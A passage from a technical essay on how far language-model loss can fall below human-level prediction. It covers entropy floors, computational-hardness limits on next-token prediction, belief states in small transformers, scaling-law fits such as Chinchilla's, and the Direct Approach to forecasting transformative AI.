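We calculated these losses for this reference. There are only sixteen fixed rules for updating two memory states, and none achieves a loss below 0.689 bits. So if we measure ability by the number of states, 0.689 is the threshold loss for this author, and any predictor with a lower loss must have more states than the author. The threshold is only 0.011 bits above the entropy floor, even though a perfect predictor needs infinitely many states.

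Having many memory states doesn't make a predictor intelligent, since a predictor with a thousand states for this source only counts ones up to 999. The example bears on the larger question because it shows that the gap in complexity between an author and a perfect predictor can be very different in size from the gap in loss between a modest predictor and the perfect one.

### The cost of exact and approximate prediction

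Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, studies the smallest machines that can produce or predict a random process, and has results on the gap in complexity between the two. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) works out the smallest generator for every source of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and compares it with the smallest exact predictor. The paper measures memory by the entropy of the machine's state, so a machine that spends nearly all its time in one state needs close to zero bits on average.

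Ruebeck and colleagues consider a coin that switches from its last result with probability $p$ and repeats it otherwise. Unless $p$ is exactly 1/2, an exact predictor has to store the last result, which takes one bit. A generator can use less memory. With $p=0.49$, a three-state generator from earlier work by Wolfgang Löhr spends 98% of its time in a state where it tosses a fair coin, and its state has an entropy of only 0.16 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues showed that the smallest generator needs even less. Prediction requires the most extra memory compared with generation when $p$ is close to 1/2.

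That is also where memory lowers the loss least. At $p=0.49$, a predictor with no memory has a loss of 1 bit and the exact predictor has a loss of $H_b(0.49)$, or 0.9997, so the bit of memory lowers the loss by only 0.0003 bits per symbol. Ruebeck and colleagues consider only exact prediction, so their measure does not distinguish a bit of memory that barely lowers the loss from one that halves it.

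Approximate prediction is the subject of Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*. They point out that most sources with a finite number of hidden states resemble the two-state author in that their perfect predictors need infinitely many states. For these sources they asked how the number of states has to grow as the permitted error shrinks. A perfect predictor's knowledge at any moment is a list of probabilities, one for each of the author's hidden states, and we can treat this list as a point in space. Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space into small boxes and keep only the box that the point falls in. If $d$ is the information about the future that this throws away, the number of boxes the predictor needs grows no faster than about

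$$\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the box-counting dimension of the set of points, a measure of how densely the points fill the space. For two versions of a source with three hidden states, they estimated $D$ at about 1.8 and 1.9. With $D=1.8$, cutting the error to a tenth takes at most about 63 times as many states.

Storing the last few symbols instead of the box can take far more memory, because the exponent in the corresponding formula has no upper limit even for simple authors. $D$ never exceeds the number of the author's hidden states. That limit is useful for an author with three states but useless for one with a billion, and nobody knows what number would be appropriate for a person.

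Marzen and Crutchfield also treat the two-state author, which they call the Simple Nonunifilar Source. They argue that the error in predicting it falls roughly exponentially with the predictor's number of states. This agrees with the table above, where each extra state cuts the excess loss to less than a third, although their error counts information lost about the whole future and not just the next symbol. When a learner sees only $T$ symbols, the noise in its estimate of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and it has no grounds for adding a state that removes less error than that. When they ran a standard statistical method on data from the source, the average number of states it inferred grew in proportion to $\log T$. At that rate, a learner would have to square the number of symbols it sees to justify doubling its number of states.

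### How far a short memory goes

An author with a great many hidden states might seem to require a predictor with a long memory. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that on average it doesn't. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the past and the future of a text, meaning the number of bits by which knowing everything so far reduces uncertainty about everything still to come. They compared a perfect predictor that sees the whole past with the best predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ symbols, and found that

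$$\text{average excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{I}{\ell}.$$

The proof divides the text into blocks of $\ell$ symbols. Within a block, the total extra loss from not having read the earlier text is at most the information that text holds about the block, which is at most $I$. The average extra loss per symbol is therefore at most $I/\ell$. Intuitively, each symbol that is predicted worse for lack of the earlier text also reveals something about that text, and the block can reveal at most $I$ bits in total.

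If the author has $n$ hidden states, $I$ is at most $\log n$. For an author with a million states, $I$ is at most 20 bits, so a predictor that sees only the last 200 symbols is within 20/200 = 0.1 bits per symbol of perfect, even if the current state depends on something written a thousand pages earlier. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeats one long random string of 0s and 1s forever. A predictor could track its position in the string by counting, but it can also look at the last few dozen symbols, which almost always identify the position. The bound can also be very loose. For the two-state author at $\ell=1$, it is 1 bit, while the actual excess is 0.011 bits.

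In contrast to Yudkowsky's examples, the result shows that a predictor with a much shorter memory than the author's gets almost the same loss as one that keeps track of everything. Sharan and colleagues saw this as partly a negative result, because they thought average error was a poor measure for language. The main message of a story isn't in any one short passage, and a predictor that misses it can still have a nearly perfect average error. They suggested giving more weight to less common words or testing only at chosen points, which is closer to asking questions about the text than to predicting it.

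Two things limit what the theorem implies for language models. First, $I$ is unknown for human text. Marzen and Crutchfield note that sources with a finite number of states always have a finite $I$, but other sources may not. If a longer document keeps providing more information about what follows, $I$ grows without limit and the theorem does not apply. Second, the predictor can be too large to build. The simplest predictor of this type is a table that lists, for every possible sequence of $\ell$ symbols, how often each symbol came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 200, the table would have around $10^{940}$ rows.

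Sharan and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could learn from much less data. In principle it could, because a source with $n$ states and $d$ symbols has only about $n^2+nd$ parameters, so a modest amount of data contains enough information to identify them. But they proved that for some such sources, any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time needs around

$$d^{\,\log n/\epsilon}$$

symbols to get within $\epsilon$ of perfect, which is about as many as the table needs. The proof assumes that a certain class of logical puzzles is as hard as computer scientists believe.

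For small alphabets they rely on a different problem, parity with noise. Suppose the author has a secret list of positions in a row of random bits. After the row, the author writes 1 if the bits at those positions add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise, with an occasional mistake. This is easy to write, and easy to predict with the list. A learner without the list can't tell when it is getting close, because a list with even one wrong position predicts no better than a coin flip. The best known method is only slightly faster than trying every possible list.

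In a case like this, a trained model's loss can be well above the threshold even though the computation it lacks is one that any schoolchild could do once told the rule. Because the author knows the rule, the excess belongs to $e$, the ordinary part of the loss, and not to $s$, the part that no author could have removed. So a large excess loss doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining predictions require great intelligence.

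### Text that no efficient program can predict

In the examples so far, a predictor given the right parameters could make each prediction with almost no computation. Other texts are hard to predict even with the right parameters, because the predictions themselves take too much computation. Computer scientists call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Ordinary language models are efficient in this sense, since a transformer's computation grows roughly with the square of the length of the text.

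Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, showed that for some kinds of text it is easy to work out how probable a complete document is but extremely hard to work out the probability of the next symbol. (An autoregressive model is one that produces text symbol by symbol, as language models do.) Take a document that consists of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One of their formulas is

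$$(A_1\lor\lnot A_2\lor A_3)\land(A_1\lor\lnot A_4),$$

which the values 1101 satisfy. Anyone can check a finished document quickly. An author can also write one quickly, by choosing the values first and then making up a formula that they satisfy. But the reader of the formula has to predict the first value before seeing any of them, and to know which values have a probability above zero, the reader has to know which solutions exist. That is the satisfiability problem, which most computer scientists believe no efficient program can always solve.

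Lin and colleagues proved that an efficient next-symbol model can represent all texts of this kind only if its number of parameters grows faster than any fixed power of the text's length. More training data and computing time don't help, because the limit applies to the finished model, however its parameters were found. The proof assumes something slightly stronger than the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives a related result from P ≠ NP alone, showing that an efficient language model combined with an easily checked rule can define a set of texts that no efficient next-token model reproduces exactly.

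Lin and colleagues also considered models that are not subject to the limit. One type writes some hidden text before the visible text, so it can choose the values before the formula, just as the author does. But the probability that such a model gives to a particular visible document is hard to calculate, so its loss is hard to measure or to reduce by ordinary training. The text is hard for a standard language model because the model must commit to probabilities in the order in which the author chose to write things down.

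These results don't settle how much loss is at stake, because they concern the worst case as texts become arbitrarily long. A model that gave the right probabilities for all but one in a billion formulas would not be exact, but its average loss would be barely higher than an exact model's. A result about average loss requires problems that are hard in nearly every instance.

A one-way function, like a good hash function, is easy to calculate, but no efficient program can reverse it except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though most cryptographers believe they do. One can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses.

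A program could pick a random 256-bit seed, stretch it to 10,000 pseudorandom bits, and write out those bits followed by the seed. The seed determines the whole document, so the document's entropy is 256 bits and the entropy floor is 256/10,256, or about 0.025 bits per symbol. A predictor with unlimited computing power could approach that floor by trying every seed once it had read enough of the string. An efficient predictor reading from left to right can't distinguish the 10,000 bits from coin tosses or recover the seed from them, so its loss is about 1 bit per symbol throughout. Nearly all of that loss is excess over the entropy floor, and no model that we could run will remove it.

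Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove a general version in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. If one-way functions exist, an efficient program can generate text on which every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, so the excess per token doesn't disappear in longer documents. They also show that text from the same sources can be efficiently compressed to exactly its entropy on average. In the example, a compressor that can see the whole file keeps only the 256-bit seed at the end, because it can regenerate the rest from it. A next-token predictor has to predict the string before it sees the seed.

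Mazor and colleagues prove that next-token prediction is equivalent, to within 2 bits over an entire text, to compression that preserves alphabetical order, meaning that if one text comes before another, its code does too. This ordering requirement is the only difference between next-token prediction and ordinary compression. If one-way functions did not exist even in a weakened form, the requirement would not matter, and anyone with a nearly optimal efficient compressor could turn it into a next-token predictor about as good.

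The best loss that an efficient predictor can reach on text of this kind is thus higher than the entropy floor. In Xu and colleagues' definition, it is the value of $H_{\mathcal V}$ when $\mathcal V$ contains all efficient predictors. This loss divides the interval between the threshold loss and the entropy floor into two parts. In the upper part, superhuman computation is both necessary and possible. No person or machine can reach the losses in the lower part, so if the text contains well-made hashes, even a highly intelligent model cannot become the perfect predictor of Yudkowsky's argument.

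The width of the unreachable part for human text depends on how much cryptographic output people put online. At the invented figure of 0.00008 nats per token for hashes and products of primes, it would be very narrow, but a model's error on such a passage can still be large. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state the prime factors of a large number, which are easy to generate as a whole. It shows that if factoring is hard, every efficient next-token model's distribution over these documents is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true one, where 1 means no overlap. A standard inequality converts this distance into an excess loss of at least 4 nats for the whole document. The true excess is larger when the factors have many digits, but it occurs only once per document.

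### Belief states inside small transformers

None of these theorems covers what training finds. A predictor of the two-state author could reach 92% of the gain by storing the last symbol, and trained networks might always stop at such shortcuts. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using sources whose perfect predictors they could work out in advance.

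Shai and colleagues call a perfect predictor's list of probabilities for the author's hidden states its belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities that the author writes $x$ while moving from one state to another, then after seeing $x$ the predictor's new belief state is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two-state author, the belief state after $n$ ones is $1/(n+1)$ for A and $n/(n+1)$ for B. Applying the formula to one more 1 gives $1/(n+2)$ and $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which are the same expressions with $n+1$ in place of $n$. The author never does this calculation, because it doesn't have to infer its own state.

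Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and writes the letters A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, then writes the letter matching its current state with probability 0.85. The perfect predictor's belief states, drawn as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The transformer had four layers and carried 64 numbers per position from layer to layer (its residual stream). Its input was ten letters at a time and did not include the hidden states.

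After training, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for the belief states in those 64 numbers. They found a two-dimensional plane in which the points closely reproduced the fractal. Two checks showed that the regression had not simply forced the fractal onto unrelated numbers. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each input had the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. And when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%.

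The researchers used a second source to separate the belief state from the next-token prediction. This source produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and starts again. Its perfect predictor has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit but not for later ones. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers found the belief states only when they combined all the layers.

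In these cases, training to predict an author's output clearly produced an inference that the author doesn't make. The inference is modest, and the authors had at most five hidden states and three symbols. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network trained on an author's text can only contain a copy of the author's process.

Shai and colleagues found that this structure emerged gradually during training. For both sources, the regression error fell as the loss approached the best possible loss. They report no loss at which the fractal suddenly appears, and the gradual improvement gives little reason to expect one.

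The probabilities they list for Mess3 let us estimate roughly how much the structure reduces the loss. A predictor with no memory has a loss of $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits per letter. One that uses only the last letter has a loss of 1.237. The entropy floor lies between 1.110 and 1.173. The upper bound is the loss of a predictor that uses the last two letters, and the lower bound is the loss of one that also receives the true hidden state from two steps back. So the last letter alone provides between 73% and 85% of the learnable gain. A predictor that uses only that letter has three belief states, one for each letter, which don't form a fractal. To get below its loss, which is 0.06 to 0.13 bits above the floor, a transformer has to combine letters, and each finer level of detail in the fractal then reduces the loss by less.

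For the other source, by contrast, the last bit alone doesn't help predict the next one. The last two bits help only when the next bit is the third of its group. Since the predictor may not know where the groups begin, using those two bits lowers the loss from 1 bit to 0.918. The lowest possible loss is 0.667, because two of every three bits are random. Most of the gain therefore comes only after the predictor has worked out where the groups begin, which takes a longer stretch of text. Even for toy sources as small as these two, how far above the lowest possible loss a network can be without doing any real inference depends on the source.

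A low loss also doesn't determine how the network represents what it has inferred. Shai and colleagues mention that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the second source perfectly, but linear regression can't recover the belief states from it. They showed that the trained networks represent belief states, but did not test whether the networks calculate them by anything like the formula above. The theory they rely on describes optimal predictors, and they list the effect of falling short of the optimum as an open problem. For natural language, the complete belief state would have more dimensions than any residual stream, so a language model could at best keep a compressed version of it.

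## How far current models are from the lowest possible loss

Researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss to within a narrow range for a toy source like Mess3, but they can only estimate it for human text. They do this by having people guess upcoming text, by counting patterns in books and by extrapolating the losses of language models. The estimates range from about 0.5 to 1.3 bits per character, partly because the methods measure different things.

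### Estimates from people and from counting

In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess a passage one character at a time, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. From the number of guesses they needed, he calculated that the entropy with 100 characters of context was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at around that length of context. Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fit a steady fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of characters of context. If that fall never stopped, the entropy per character would approach zero.

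Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets in 1978. Their subjects divided their money among the 27 symbols, and money on the right symbol paid 27 for 1. A subject's loss is $\log_2 27$, or 4.75 bits, minus the average number of times the money doubles per character. Cover and King arrived at about 1.3 bits, which means the money grew by a factor of about 11 per character. A bettor who doesn't know the true probabilities wins less in the long run than one who does, so the result is an upper bound on the lowest possible loss.

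*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the entropy of English prose without using people or a language model. It takes books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, removes everything except letters and spaces, and counts which character follows each recurring string. The estimate is 0.77 bits per character, compared with 0.74 for long prose by GPT-5. Unlike a loss measured on fresh text, this kind of estimate can fall below the entropy floor, because it doesn't test a predictor on text it hasn't seen.

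The lowest possible loss also varies widely between kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues report the loss of Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, on 19 sources in The Pile, a public collection of text. Its loss is 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on court opinions, 0.67 on web pages and 1.11 on school mathematics problems. A program generates the mathematics problems and picks their numbers at random, so much of the 1.11 is probably entropy that no model could remove.

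Chinchilla's loss on Project Gutenberg books is 0.55 bits per byte, well below the 0.77 estimated by counting recurring strings. Counting may miss much of what makes prose predictable, but copies of old books are all over the web, and Chinchilla may have memorised some of them. Jurassic-1, a larger model from another company, has a loss of 0.89 on the same books.

### The fitted floor, worked through

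Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

in nats per token. Chinchilla has $N = 7\times10^{10}$ parameters and $D = 1.4\times10^{12}$ training tokens. The second term is then 406.4/4,868, or 0.083, and the third is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.94, of which 0.25 is excess over the fitted floor.

That comes to about 250 nats over 1,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. Chinchilla would give a typical passage of that length a probability more than $10^{100}$ times smaller than a predictor at the fitted floor would. By this measure it is far from optimal, although its loss per token is only 15% above the floor.

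Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered 245 training runs from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts by extracting the position and colour of every dot, where the colour represents the loss. The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponent 0.2849 to 0.28, which adds about 13% to the data term when $D$ is $10^{11}$. Their optimisation program also averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it found the best fit. The original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The published uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

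After leaving out five runs that had very little data for their size, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

The table gives the result of each version for a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, in nats per token.

| Fit | Fitted floor | Excess from limited size | Excess from limited data | Total excess | Predicted loss |
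|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| The same, with unrounded exponents | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five runs included | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.12 | 2.01 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 5%, but the total excess in the last row is half that in the first. This is because the training runs constrain the loss directly, while the estimated floor depends on how the curve continues where nobody has trained a model.

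The fitted floor in the third row has a standard error of 0.03 nats. In the invented table of superhuman abilities, the threshold loss was 0.00158 nats above the entropy floor, so the standard error is about 20 times that gap. If the invented figures were right and the fitted floor were the entropy floor, Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.16 nats would be about 100 times the gap. An error of 0.03 nats in the floor would still leave Chinchilla far above the threshold, but a model with an excess of 0.02 nats could be on either side of it.

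According to the third row's formula, halving the excess takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the text, and so about 49 times the computation. This is a 2022 result for one model design trained on one private text collection, and later models have better data and training methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to balance model size against data. But that advice depends on how fast the two excess terms shrink, so it can be right even if the estimate of the floor is wrong.

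### Why a fitted floor can miss the entropy floor

The constant $E$ may be considerably higher than the entropy of natural text, though *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) still equates the two. One reason is that $E$ includes the extra loss on text like ciphers that no transformer learns to break. All the runs in a fit also usually share a maximum context length, so $E$ includes the loss from missing any clue further back than the model can read.

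The fitted floor would also include any loss that models learn to remove only at sizes beyond the fit. Suppose that models learn to forecast some kind of event only once they have over a trillion parameters, and that this lowers their loss by 0.02 nats per token. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest fitted run had about 16 billion parameters, so their data wouldn't include this improvement, and the fitted floor would be 0.02 nats too high. Reaching a fitted floor therefore wouldn't prove that a model had nothing left to learn, and what remained could include superhuman abilities.

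The fit can also underestimate the lowest possible loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same formula to models that classify sprays of particles from collisions into 210 types. Some sprays are truly ambiguous, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but the fit gave a constant close to zero. The paper reports only an upper limit of about 0.2 for the constant and does not treat it as the true lowest possible loss.

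Other researchers have left out the constant term. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues used formulas such as $L=(N_c/N)^{\alpha}$, where $N_c$ is a constant, so the loss falls towards zero as models grow. Gwern Branwen relied on this work in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, when he wrote that progress was "not even half way there in terms of absolute likelihood loss". With Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.01 and an excess of 0.19, so further scaling could reduce its loss by less than a tenth. Branwen may still have been right that there was a long way to go, since most of the loss is entropy and ability depends on the excess.

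The choice of formula affects the shape of the fitted curve as well as the loss at which it levels off. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. Leaving out the constant $E$ changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the fitting error by almost a factor of ten. The paper adds that fitting only the excess loss would require an extremely accurate value of $E$, which researchers often can't get without first fitting the whole curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of fitting methods, applied one of Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to newer training runs and repeatedly found that the best amount of training data was a single example.

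*Skaling* (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and a newer one to part of a grid of training runs, then used them to predict the rest. When the fit used an L-shaped subset of one grid, the older formula's error on the most distant runs was about six times the newer one's. When it used a fuller set of runs, the errors were nearly equal. Because the older formula can be this wrong within the range of real models, its predictions for a model of infinite size don't deserve much trust.

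### How far prediction improves with more context

Scheibner and colleagues measured how a model's loss depends on the amount of preceding text. They used three open models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. They sampled 30,000 long web documents, calculated the loss at each position and converted it to bits per character.

The loss kept falling as the context grew, up to the longest context tested, about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Shannon expected a plateau at about 100 characters. The fall was much slower than Hilberg proposed, however. Beyond 1,000 characters, the results for the three models from large developers agreed almost perfectly. The fourth model, trained on at most a hundredth as much data, showed the same pattern at a somewhat higher loss.

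The entropy floor for long web documents must therefore be lower than these models' loss at 1,000 characters. It may have no single value, since it could keep falling with more context for as long as the documents last. Scheibner and colleagues think the floor could conceivably approach zero, though their data also fit a small positive limit.

The researchers also found that as the model read further, it became almost certain of an increasing share of tokens, and the remaining tokens became slightly easier to predict on average. These two changes contributed about equally to the fall in loss. The results for English Wikipedia were similar to those for web text, but poems had a higher loss that seemed to level off. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because dependencies in poems span shorter distances or because the models had seen less poetry.

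They left out every document shorter than 4,096 tokens. Long web pages may repeat themselves more than short ones, which could make late tokens look more predictable than they are in most training text.

The models' agreement doesn't show that they are close to the entropy floor, since all four are transformers trained largely on web text and may miss the same things. Scheibner and colleagues compared each model's loss with its own average uncertainty about the next token, and for three models the two matched at long context. They caution that the match has more than one explanation. For example, the memoryless predictor of the two-state author has an average uncertainty exactly equal to its loss, but that loss is 0.133 bits above the floor.

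A model may use the earlier text to work out what kind of document it is reading, in ever finer detail. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits Scheibner and colleagues' curve with a theory in which a reader who doesn't yet know the rules of a text learns them as it goes. In that theory, the curve's slow fall at long context comes mostly from the reader's remaining uncertainty about the rules. Learning the rules this way requires keeping careful track of details over thousands of words, which people do badly, but no single step has to be beyond a person. A predictor with unlimited memory and human powers of inference could get at least some of the same gain.

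The paper also estimates the noise in the measured curve at long context as about 0.02 bits per character. OLMo 2 averages 4.79 characters per token on this text, so the noise is about 0.07 nats per token, nearly half of the excess that Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives for Chinchilla.

### Losses published since 2025

The labs that build the strongest commercial models rarely publish their training losses or scaling fits. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate how far a frontier model's loss is above any estimate of the lowest possible loss. Most published figures come from open projects that train smaller models.

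Before starting a training run in spring 2026, researchers at Marin, a project that develops language models in public, announced that they expected a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The model is a mixture of experts, with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses only 16 billion for each token. Training took about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and the final loss was lower than the forecast.

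This was a real test because the researchers couldn't adjust the forecast afterwards. It supports using scaling laws to predict the next model's loss, but it provides little evidence about the lowest possible loss. Fits with quite different values for that limit predict nearly the same loss for models not much larger than those in the fit. We also can't compare 2.252 with Chinchilla's 1.94, because the two models use different text and tokenizers.

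Marin has also released Delphi, a family of base models made for studying scaling. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of one model's description, cites a 2026 post by Will Held and the Marin community whose title claims scaling laws that hold 300 times past the fit. The models were trained on a mixture of mostly English web text. Because they had no later training, their losses still directly measure how well they predict such text. Further training to answer questions may make a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, so a loss measured on a finished product can overstate how far its base model is from the lowest possible loss.

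### Turning excess loss into a length of text

An excess of 0.16 nats per token is hard to interpret on its own. Epoch AI, the research institute where Besiroglu and colleagues worked, proposed the Direct Approach, which converts the excess into the amount of text a judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's. Matthew Barnett, one of the method's inventors, had earlier extrapolated the trend in models' perplexity to see when it would reach estimates of human perplexity. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he explains that he came to think this extrapolation overlooked important details. The Direct Approach doesn't depend on how well people predict tokens.

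Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that a model whose work nobody can distinguish from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can be excellent at Go and still play in an obviously inhuman way.

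The judge is an ideal one at first, who knows the probabilities that both the human source and the model give to every token. The judge starts at even odds and multiplies the odds after each token by the ratio of the two probabilities. If a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds moves towards "human" by an average of $\Delta$ per token, where $\Delta$ is the model's excess loss over the entropy floor. The judge stops on reaching a confidence of $\gamma$, which takes about

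$$n \approx s\cdot\frac{(2\gamma-1)\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{\Delta}$$

tokens. For an ideal judge $s=1$. For a person, $s$ is a slowdown factor, the number of times more text that a person needs.

To tell a model's text from human text with 90% confidence, an ideal judge needs a number of tokens equal to 1.76 divided by the model's excess loss. With an excess of 0.16, that is only about 11 tokens. A person who is 50 times slower than the ideal judge needs about 560 tokens, or a page. As *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains, halving the excess doubles the amount of text required.

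To forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, Barnett and Besiroglu had to choose a slowdown and a length of text. They asked Epoch staff and got wide ranges. The middle 70% of the distribution for the slowdown runs from about 10 to 289, with a midpoint of about 53. For the length, it runs from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. At the midpoints, a model would pass with an excess loss of 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0045 nats per token, which is about 1/35 of Chinchilla's.

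The computation needed to get there depends heavily on which fitted formula is used. With the balance of model size and data that uses the least computation, Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded formula gives about $6\times10^{34}$ operations, and Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives about $3\times10^{32}$, 200 times less. Both are far larger than the largest run that Barnett and Besiroglu mention, at around $10^{25}$. Barnett and Besiroglu present such figures as rough upper bounds, since a model might become transformative without imitating people so well. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which lets readers choose their own inputs, carries a warning that its outputs aren't the authors' considered forecasts.

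The method also depends on the fitted floor being equal to the entropy floor. If the entropy floor is 0.05 nats lower, an ideal judge could identify even an infinitely large model of this family after about 35 tokens, and a person with a slowdown of 53 could do so after about 1,900. No amount of scaling would then bring the model to 21,000 tokens. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists the continuation of current scaling laws among the method's key assumptions.

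Barnett and Besiroglu also treat the statistics of language as constant throughout a text, though they acknowledge that this isn't accurate. Scheibner and colleagues found that a model's loss is lower late in a long document than near the beginning, so this simplification can matter over the lengths in question. The amount of evidence each token gives a judge may change too.

A more basic difficulty is that excess loss measures the average evidence per token in text people wrote, while a judge trying to catch a model reads text the model wrote. The average evidence per token is then $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, and the loss doesn't determine it. In the kettle example, where writers choose "whistle" 60% of the time and the model gives it 90%, the average evidence is 0.31 nats if a person writes the sentence and 0.23 if the model does. The gap can be much larger. Suppose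 a model is perfect except that it gives 1% of its probability at every token to words no person would ever write there. Its excess loss is only 0.01 nats, so the formula predicts that a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 8,800 tokens. But the model would write one of these words about once every 100 tokens, which any reader would notice.

People would also be slow to notice some differences, such as slightly too many semicolons, so a single slowdown factor seems unlikely to fit all kinds of error. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to check this. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when 90% sure who wrote it, and the researchers would compare their speed with an ideal judge's. At the time of their report, nobody had tested the method empirically.

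The Direct Approach estimates when a model becomes good enough that people can't tell its work from theirs. Even if all its assumptions held, this estimate wouldn't answer the question about the threshold loss, because it wouldn't show whether the model had by then learned to do things that people can't. A human judge might not notice that a model lacks an ability no human has.

### Which improvements come next

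Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky matters most if models far from optimal loss still have plenty of ordinary things to learn before superhuman skills become worth learning. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, called quanta, and that a model learns the most frequently used ones first. If the $k$-th most common quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and each reduces the loss by the same amount when it helps, the excess loss after learning $n$ of them is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The loss then falls smoothly even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

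Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 parity puzzles that varied widely in frequency. Small networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, each one rather suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. They then measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of real text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes, as if many quanta each helped a little. We can't tell from these losses how much of the 5 to 10 bits is entropy, so we also can't tell how many easy improvements are left.

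Difficulty for humans doesn't affect this order, so the theory also implies that a model may learn a superhuman forecasting skill before some rarely used piece of common knowledge. But the theory assumes that all quanta are equally easy to learn, which is probably not true for real models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that the detail a model captures depends on its capacity, the precision of its arithmetic and how clear a signal the training procedure gets from the data. A model may learn a skill with a weak or noisy signal much later than the skill's frequency would suggest.

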